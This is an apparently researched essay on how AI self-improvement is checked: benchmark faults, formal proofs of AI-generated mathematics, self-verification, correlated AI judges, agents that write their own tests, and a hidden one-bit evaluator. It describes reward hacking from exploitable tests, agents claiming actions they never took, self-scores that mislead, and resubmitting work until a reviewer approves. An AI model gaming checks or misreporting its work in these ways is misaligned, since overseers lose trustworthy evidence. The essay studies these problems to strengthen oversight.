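A test that accepts only 1% of wrong candidates sounds strict. Whether it is strict enough depends on how many wrong candidates it sees.

Suppose a system proposes 100,000 changes and 1 in 1,000 is correct. That makes 100 correct changes and 99,900 wrong ones. If the test accepts every correct change and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts 100 + 999 = 1,099 changes in total, and only about 9% of them are correct. In general, if r is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct ones that the test accepts and f is the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then

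share of accepted candidates that are correct = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

The next table keeps r at 1 in 1,000 and t at 100%, and improves the test.

| Wrong candidates the test accepts | Wrong changes that get through | Share of accepted changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 1% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 91% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 99% |

Most accepted changes are correct only if the test accepts wrong candidates at a lower rate than the share of candidates that are correct. Adding a second test can be an easy way to achieve this. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and each test accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. With one test, about 9% of accepted changes are correct. With two tests whose errors are unrelated, only 0.01% of wrong candidates pass both, so about 91% of accepted changes are correct. The second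 test adds nothing if it overlooks the same mistakes as the first.

A more capable system can help because more of its candidates are correct. If 1 in 10 is correct, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the incorrect ones, then 92% of the candidates that pass are correct. But developers tend to move on to harder problems once a system does well on easy ones, and the share of its candidates that are correct then falls again.

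If a test contains a flaw that a candidate can exploit for a perfect score, a stronger search is more likely to find it. If 1 candidate in a million exploits the flaw by chance, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding it, a search through a million has a 63% chance, and a search through 5 million has a chance of over 99%. Once the search finds an exploit, a loop that favours high scores will build on it, because no legitimate solution can score higher.

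These figures assume that the search is blind. A system that trains on its scores does worse, because each candidate that passes because of a flaw in the test makes similar candidates more likely. Reward hacking can develop this way without any intention to cheat. Reusing one test set also causes a statistical problem, even when each test is sound.

### Faults in well-known benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that developers had screened to remove bad tests. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

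The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official fix may pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so its score partly measures memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, went through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair. Their sources include a July 2026 OpenAI post about telling signal from noise in coding evaluations. They also audited several official checkers, and counted a fault only when they had run an example that exposed it.

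| Benchmark | What it tests | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Specialist computer work | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | Long coding tasks | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a fix with one part missing |
| MCP-Atlas | Use of software tools, marked by a model | On identical input, the verdict changes on 72 of 500 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 6 of the 33 tasks that ran properly accept a defective output |
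| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 3 of the 39 tasks that ran properly accept a defective output |

For Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of evaluator code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second AI agent tried to refute each one and failed for 158. The team could run examples for 70 of these. The runs confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive. The models raised many false leads, but these did little harm because the team ran the code to decide which faults counted. The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher than 27, since many suspected faults were never conclusively tested.

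OpenAI found tests that were too strict, while Zhang and colleagues found mostly tests that were too lenient. The findings probably differ because OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, which is where overly strict tests show up. Lenient tests are harder to notice because they affect problems that models appear to solve, and a rising score doesn't prompt anyone to investigate.

### Writing a checker for a task that has none

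Most real tasks come without a test suite, and people can't write one for each. To fill the gap, Veritas gives a coding agent the task and its starting files, and the agent writes a checker before any attempt exists and without seeing a reference solution. A quick trial then sends the checker back for one repair if it crashes or accepts something known to be wrong. (A system that writes tests for its own work raises a further question of independence.)

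Zhang and colleagues give the agent three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the checker will receive, such as the database before and after the attempt. If the database and the agent's messages disagree, the database decides, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law, finance and airline operations, which the agent can search for requirements that the task leaves out.
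- Nine principles for writing checks, such as judging the outcome and ignoring details that the task leaves open.

A good checker can reject a wrong program without having the official answers. In one task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, but it was given signals only from an undamaged plate. A general-purpose coding agent wrote a checker that tested only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas checker rejected the placeholder because it simulated damage at three points it selected and required an answer within 3 cm of each.

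Zhang and colleagues compared the generated checkers with official ones whose verdicts they had tested first. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce. Veritas scored 0.787 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.726 for the best general-purpose agent using the same language model. If half of all verdicts are passes, 0.787 means agreement on about 89% of attempts. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas scored 0.465, compared with 0.387.

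Veritas's lead on τ²-bench is smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of the rival agent, and the team ran most configurations only once. With one of the three other model families they tried, the vendor's own agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared. The evidence for the ranking is therefore weaker than the evidence for what kinds of mistakes the checkers make.

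Generated checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions and failed to reject 11% of the deliberately damaged ones. If a self-improvement loop relied on checkers with those rates, and half of its candidates were correct, about 80% of the accepted candidates would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 candidates were correct, about 0.4% of the accepted ones would be. Real attempts may be harder to judge than these constructed ones, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the generated checkers inside a self-improvement loop.

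### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

AI systems have made the most public use of formal proof in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Formal proofs in Lean cover about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI said that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

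OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them a day later because of errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

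Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems, and a representative says the company published about half of the results without full verification. If the internal audit found the error, OpenAI published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them.

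OpenAI had reason to expect some mistakes. In February it had tried ten research problems without formal proofs, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said correctness was hard to establish without expert review. At least five attempts were probably right, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. For a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

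Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he worries most about the results without Lean proofs, and that he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The base-rate calculation supports him. If the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's selection let through 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of the 374 published results would be wrong, or about a fifth. Readers can't estimate the real figure without knowing more about the failures and how OpenAI filtered them out.

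### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match.

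Bastounis and colleagues first use a small example to show how a model can turn a wrong proof into one that Lean accepts. A user claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and offers the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² as proof. The claim is true, but the factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product of the factors is −1. The researchers gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model worked out the right factors and produced a proof that Lean accepted. This established the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

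One difference between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code is in a lemma that limits how fast a certain function can vary. The written version needs information about four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean version needs five because the two proofs add up different series, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code establishes the theorem and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

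Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept the mismatch, but one who reuses the paper's lemma is relying on a version that Lean never checked.

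Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, turning ambiguous mathematical prose into faithful formal language is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem for every program, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. People may still be able to check a particular translation, and software can help them. When the team pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma and asked for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

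### What people still have to check in a proof

People have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is the main practical benefit of a proof checker. If the written argument matters too, someone must compare it with the formal one or review it separately.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Lean would have accepted formal proofs of all ten, even though the claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems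 was false.

A correct proof may teach people very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the Navier–Stokes proof but have found it very difficult to get any understanding from it. Similarly, an AI research team that knows a change works, but not why, will find it harder to predict when the change will stop working.

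Later checks of OpenAI's results have been slow and partial. On 26 October the company announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. It published the argument with a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group examining the argument includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, but they stressed that their participation doesn't certify the result. A day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees results first, since this can bias the selection and let companies borrow the reputation of the people they choose. The panel recommended that companies use repositories they don't control, provide formal proofs and disclose how they select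 problems.

OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof of a third result, on the theory behind particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it. Until they release it, outsiders cannot read it or run a checker on it.

### Tasks with no tool verdict

For many tasks, no program can check the part that matters. *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) trains a model that drives a car and explains its decisions in ordinary language. A program can measure how far the planned path is from a recorded one, but it can't check whether the model gave a good reason for slowing down, such as a cyclist who might pull out.

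Zhou and colleagues used another AI model as the judge and gave it a written list of criteria. They also kept a set of driving scenes with reasoning that people had annotated. When progress on those scenes stalled, or the judge's scores changed without a matching change in results on those scenes, people reviewed difficult cases and helped revise the criteria. The reviewers could also change their own earlier scores, since the team didn't treat human judgement as infallible.

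With the third version of the judge, the reasoning score rose from 60.56 to 71.61. A separate model judge assigned this score by comparing answers with the human annotations. The average path error fell only slightly, from 2.139 to 2.117 metres, and with the first version of the judge it had risen to 2.177. The explanations may have improved without much effect on the driving, or the judges may partly reward explanations that merely sound good. The path error is useful because it reveals this uncertainty, but it can't show which possibility is correct. Judgements about which research to pursue often lack even a partial measurement like this.

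## When can a system check its own improvements?

When no program can grade a piece of work, developers often ask a model to judge it, and the easiest one to use is the model that did the work. Its judgments are useful if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, but not when the mistake that led to a bad answer also leads it to misjudge that answer.

### The generation-verification gap

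Suppose a model answers a maths problem many times and gets it right 40% of the time. It then marks its own answers and keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the kept answers are right. This rise of 24 percentage points is the generation-verification gap.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f, which writes the answers, and a verifier g, which scores them:

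gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

- x is a question, y is an answer, and f(y | x) is the probability that the generator answers x with y.
- u(x, y) is the utility, or true value, of the answer. In a maths test it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- J(f) is the expected utility, the average of u over the questions and over the answers that f gives. In the example it is the accuracy, 0.40.
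- û_g(x, y) is the verifier's estimate of the utility, such as a mark from 1 to 10. The verifier never sees u itself.
- w turns the estimate into a weight. The simplest choice is 1 for answers that reach a pass mark and 0 for all others.
- f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted generator, which gives each answer with a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)).

When a system checks itself, f and g are the same model. In the example, the gap is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers to a question more often than wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones leaves the accuracy at 40%, so the gap is zero.

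A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

The model changes only when it trains on the answers it kept. If training reproduces those answers with an error of at most ε, the new model beats the old one by at least the gap minus ε. Song and colleagues measure the two steps separately because training can raise a score for other reasons. Two of their models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned the required answer format.

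### Model size, task and repeated rounds

Song and colleagues tested models released up to 2024. Each model answered every question 128 times and marked each answer once. Almost no marking method helped the smallest models on school maths problems, even though they got some of the problems right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train them, at least when the model explained its reasoning before giving a mark.

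When the team varied the generator and the verifier separately, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. A self-improving system that gets better at producing work must therefore also get better at checking it, or its checks lose their value. Zhou and colleagues revised their driving judge because a fixed judge's feedback becomes less accurate as the model it scores approaches the judge's own limits.

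The type of task mattered as much as model size. On trivia questions, the largest model in one family was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. If a model has never learned a fact, checking the answer gives it little new information. Filtering should help more with Sudoku, because a finished grid is easy to check. On 4×4 puzzles, it raised the same model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. Smaller models in the family gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for some models to check.

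Repeating the process soon stopped helping. At every model size Song and colleagues tried, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts at a question, but less likely to find one within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and so trained themselves not to give them.

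More recent work mostly supports this picture. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 12 billion weights or more come closer to the results they would get from training with correct verdicts, while small ones often turn right answers into wrong ones. A model with 4 billion weights taught itself to do better on logic puzzles about two or three people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, but without the correct answers it couldn't teach itself to solve puzzles about six to eight people. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies that challenge the idea of a universal gap, because the benefit depends on the problem's difficulty and the abilities of the generator and the verifier.

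### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models often recognise facts they can't recall, although self-checking on trivia had looked hopeless in 2024. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could give the answer. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost recall faster than recognition.

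GPT 5.4 shows a similar difference on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning effort didn't eliminate the difference, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers at those rates, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. It would probably gain much less, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, and a model already finds its own wrong scores plausible. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers and found almost no gain on trivia, though the models were older. Davidson and colleagues compared accuracy at checking with accuracy at answering, but didn't test whether filtering improves the answers.

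In experiments, models that had a fact replaced with a new version gave the new answer when asked, but approved both the new answer and the old one. This problem could affect any system that keeps learning. Leading commercial models show traces of it with music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. If the same thing happens with code, an agent that has learned a new version of a software library could write the new commands correctly and still approve a change that uses the old ones.

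### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

Self-correction is harder than filtering because the model must find the mistake in an answer and write a better one, rather than just choose among existing answers. *AhaPro* (2026) cites an early finding by Huang and colleagues that models self-correct unreliably without outside feedback and may change right answers into wrong ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that some apparent successes depended on outside feedback and disappeared without it.

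A little arithmetic explains how revising can do harm. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of right answers that the model spoils and w the share of wrong answers that it repairs. After one revision,

new accuracy = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

Suppose the model changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 60%, but if it starts at 80%, it falls to 78%, because there are four right answers for every wrong one. Harder problems leave more wrong answers to correct, but the model probably corrects a smaller share of them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites studies in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks.

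Much of the difficulty in self-correction seems to lie in finding the mistake. *AhaPro* reports that models correct their reasoning better when someone tells them where the error is. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes a case in which a model fixes an error when a user presents it but misses the identical error in its own earlier output. The model must know how to fix the error, since it does so when the text comes from someone else.

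The early finding concerned models that had no special training in checking themselves. Training can change that result, depending on what the model is trained to do. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers didn't make it better at checking them. Training it to check its answers improved both skills, and on several benchmarks it improved the answers about as much as training the model to produce them did.

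Huang and colleagues' result is still a good warning about simply telling a model to look again, but it doesn't show a permanent limit on what models can learn. A trained checker can still miss kinds of mistakes that its training didn't cover. A self-improving system is likely to make some of those mistakes, since each new version may fail in new ways.

### When repeated checks help

If one verdict is unreliable, a natural remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. Lu proves how well this works under ideal conditions. Suppose a checker gives the correct verdict on each piece of work with a probability of at least 2/3. If it makes N independent checks of the same work, where N is odd, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

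e^(−N/18)

The 18 comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If each check accepts a bad change with probability 1/3 or less, the majority can accept it only if the share of acceptances is at least 1/6 above its expected value, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−2N(1/6)²), which is e^(−N/18). For 99 checks, the limit is about 0.4%. The limit is cautious. For nine checks it is 61%, but the true error rate is at most about 14%.

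Lu gives an example in which a checker accepts a bad answer with probability 1/4. If the answer needs a majority of three independent checks, the chance of a false acceptance falls to 5/32, or about 16%. If one acceptance out of three is enough, as when an agent resubmits the same change until a reviewer approves it, the chance rises to 37/64, or about 58%.

The theorem assumes that the checks are independent and that each is probably right about the change under review. A shared blind spot breaks these assumptions. Suppose nine judges each miss 10% of bad changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote misses about 1 bad change in 1,100. Now suppose all nine miss the same 10%, for example because none recognises a certain security flaw. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the majority vote now misses 10% of bad changes. A thousand such judges would also miss 10%, even though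 their unanimous approval would look like very strong evidence.

Voting also can't remove the mistakes that all the judges share. If the nine judges all miss the same 8% of bad changes, and the rest of their mistakes are unrelated, the vote removes nearly all the other mistakes but still misses that 8%.

Asking one model many times has a related weakness. The runs can be independent, since each may involve fresh randomness, but the majority then settles on the verdict the model usually gives. If a model accepts a certain bad change 90% of the time, a majority vote over 99 runs will almost certainly accept it. Lu's theorem shows how to reduce the noise in a checker's verdicts, but anyone relying on the checker has to establish separately that its usual verdict is correct. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that every new sample repeats errors the model learned in training.

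### How independent are AI judges?

AI judges from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted the majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

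The nine judges' vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagreed on. But difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

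A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of judges is n when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 when they always fail together (ρ = 1). Kohli's nine judges have a correlation of 0.39, so they count as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel could count as more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

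Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) found even more overlap between newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs with known labels. The three models come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table combines the results of the two studies.

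| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth this many independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Kohli's figures come from a different, more ambiguous task, so the accuracy in that row isn't comparable with the other three. Among those three, the most independent panel isn't the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how often the vote will be right. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The mixed panel reached 71%.

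Overlapping errors can also make a new version look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues ran many comparisons on samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions. In 28% of the comparisons, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair only once did not. A self-improvement loop that counted every vote separately would accept changes based on the same few questions counted ten times.

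Models are also biased in favour of their own work. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* cites evidence that they favour their own outputs while refining them. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own answers out of 10, the most common mark was 10. A generous judge can still rank answers in the right order, so this bias does less harm when the judge compares answers than when it applies a fixed pass mark. Shared blind spots affect both methods, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's Claude reviewer.

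### Agents that write their own tests

A self-improving agent can also check itself by writing tests. Tests have an advantage over asking for an opinion because a program runs them and gives a definite result, but the agent still decides what to test. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when an agent keeps rewriting both its work and its tests.

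Each agent worked on a program that plays old Atari video games. It started with a weak program and a set of tests, and had ten rounds to improve them. In each round, a language model read the current code and test results, then submitted a new program and new tests. The agent's tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers separately measured how well each program played over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games could also behave slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous move.

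Seven models played five games, which gave 35 final programs. All 35 had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random moves. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect 1.00 on the model's own tests but scored −21, the lowest possible score, in the hidden games. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored −21. Random play scores −20.7, so "worse than random" overstates the difference for these six, but they were still useless despite their nearly perfect self-scores.

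Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. Some agents never found a good way to play, and their tests were too easy to reveal this. Others found one and later overwrote it. In one run of the ball-and-bricks game Breakout, a program's true score rose to 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate on its own tests stayed close to 1.00. Both failures can happen without the agent cheating. If it misunderstands how the ball bounces, it can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test.

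The researchers tried three ways to make self-written tests more reliable:

- The agent could only make its tests stricter.
- A new program had to beat a trivial one.
- The agent's own tests decided whether to keep a new program, and a rejection restored the previous program and tests.

The first two lowered the final Breakout score for four of the six models in the main comparison. Stricter tests don't help if they cover the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing worse than its predecessor. Restoring the previous version produced mixed results.

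### What self-made evidence can't distinguish

Guo and colleagues also use a bound to explain when such rules must fail. The bound applies to any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see, such as its test results. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the results when a new version is at least as good as the old one, and let P₋ be the distribution when it is worse. The gate accepts the results in a set A and rejects all others.

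It makes two kinds of error:

- False rejection: α = 1 − P₊(A), the chance that a good version produces a result outside A.
- False acceptance: β = P₋(A), the chance that a bad version produces a result inside A.

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − (P₊(A) − P₋(A))

The total variation distance, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to any set of results. The difference for A can't be larger than that, so

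α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

A gate that sometimes decides at random does no better, because its errors are an average over gates that don't.

Suppose good versions pass the agent's tests 95% of the time and bad versions pass 90% of the time. The pass rates differ by only 0.05, so the two error rates of any gate that relies on these tests must add up to at least 95%. For example, a gate that accepts every version that passes wrongly rejects 5% of good versions and accepts 90% of bad ones. A coin toss has error rates that add up to 100%, so the tests are barely better than chance. If good versions pass a hidden check 90% of the time and bad versions pass it 20% of the time, a gate that uses only this check has error rates of 10% and 20%, which add up to 30%.

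The bound holds for every rule that uses the same evidence, but some self-written tests can still work. If an agent tests a small function on every possible input, against correct expected outputs, the distance is 1 and the bound allows a gate with no errors. Self-checking fails when good and bad versions produce similar evidence, for example when a program and its tests contain the same mistake.

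### A hidden check with a one-bit answer

The researchers' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent continues to write and use its own tests, but an outside check makes the decision:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. A fixed evaluator runs the new program and the current one on hidden games. These are separate from the games used to measure the final result.
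3. It accepts the new program unless its score is lower than the current one's by more than a set tolerance.
4. After a rejection, the system restores the previous program and tests.
5. The agent learns only whether the evaluator accepted or rejected the change. This is a single bit of information.

SEAL raised the average Breakout score for all six models. The table also shows a version that revealed the evaluator's scores to the agent. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the number after ± is half the distance between the best and worst run. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

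| Model | No protection | Own tests decide | SEAL | Scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
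| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Three runs per model are very few, and the ranges with and without SEAL overlap for four of the six models. The fact that all six improved is more convincing than any single model's result. If SEAL had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going up would be 1 in 64. On three other games, SEAL improved 9 of 12 results, tied on two and did slightly worse on one.

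The case for keeping the scores secret is weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well when the agent could see them, and Gemini-3-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 did nearly as well. Only Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.5 lost most of their advantage, and Doubao's results varied greatly between runs.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the outside check. The conditions in the table didn't all give the agents the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with equal attempts, on four models. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to reject a change and restore the old version. The outside check added 1.5 points on average, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the agent's own tests did slightly better. These results support an outside check less strongly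 than the main table does, but four models on one game are too small a sample to be conclusive.

The hidden evaluator also makes mistakes. In a longer run, it accepted two early changes and rejected the next 19. The second accepted change raised the evaluator's score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the program's true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The tolerance creates another risk, because each accepted program becomes the new standard. With a tolerance of 10%, ten successive declines of 10% could all pass, leaving the score at about 35% of its starting value.

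Lu adds that the hidden games can't safely be reused indefinitely, even if they are kept secret, because a one-bit answer still gives the agent some information about them. SEAL also needs a score that a program can read, which Breakout has. When work has no such score, a person or another model with its own blind spots has to provide the outside check.

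## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

A person checking the system from outside may have too much to read, or may be unable to judge the work even with plenty of time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both as reasons people struggle to supervise AI systems. The two problems need different remedies, because hiring more reviewers helps with volume but does little if none of them can understand the work.

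### When there is too much to read

Suppose reviewers read every change to a codebase and catch 60% of the defects. AI tools then increase output eightfold, about the rise Anthropic reports in its merged code, while the hours available for review stay the same. If the reviewers read as carefully as before, they can cover only 1/8 of the changes, so they catch 1/8 × 60% = 7.5% of the defects.

If reviewers catch 60 defects a month and the monthly total rises from 100 to 800, the number that get through rises from 40 to 740. That is more than 18 times as many, although the code is no worse and the reviewers are no less careful.

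Reviewers can catch more defects by choosing which changes to read. If they could pick out the one-eighth of changes that contained half the defects, they would catch 30% of all defects. But they would have to know which changes were risky before reading them, and a harmful change that looked routine would probably get no review.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main codebase.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

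| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
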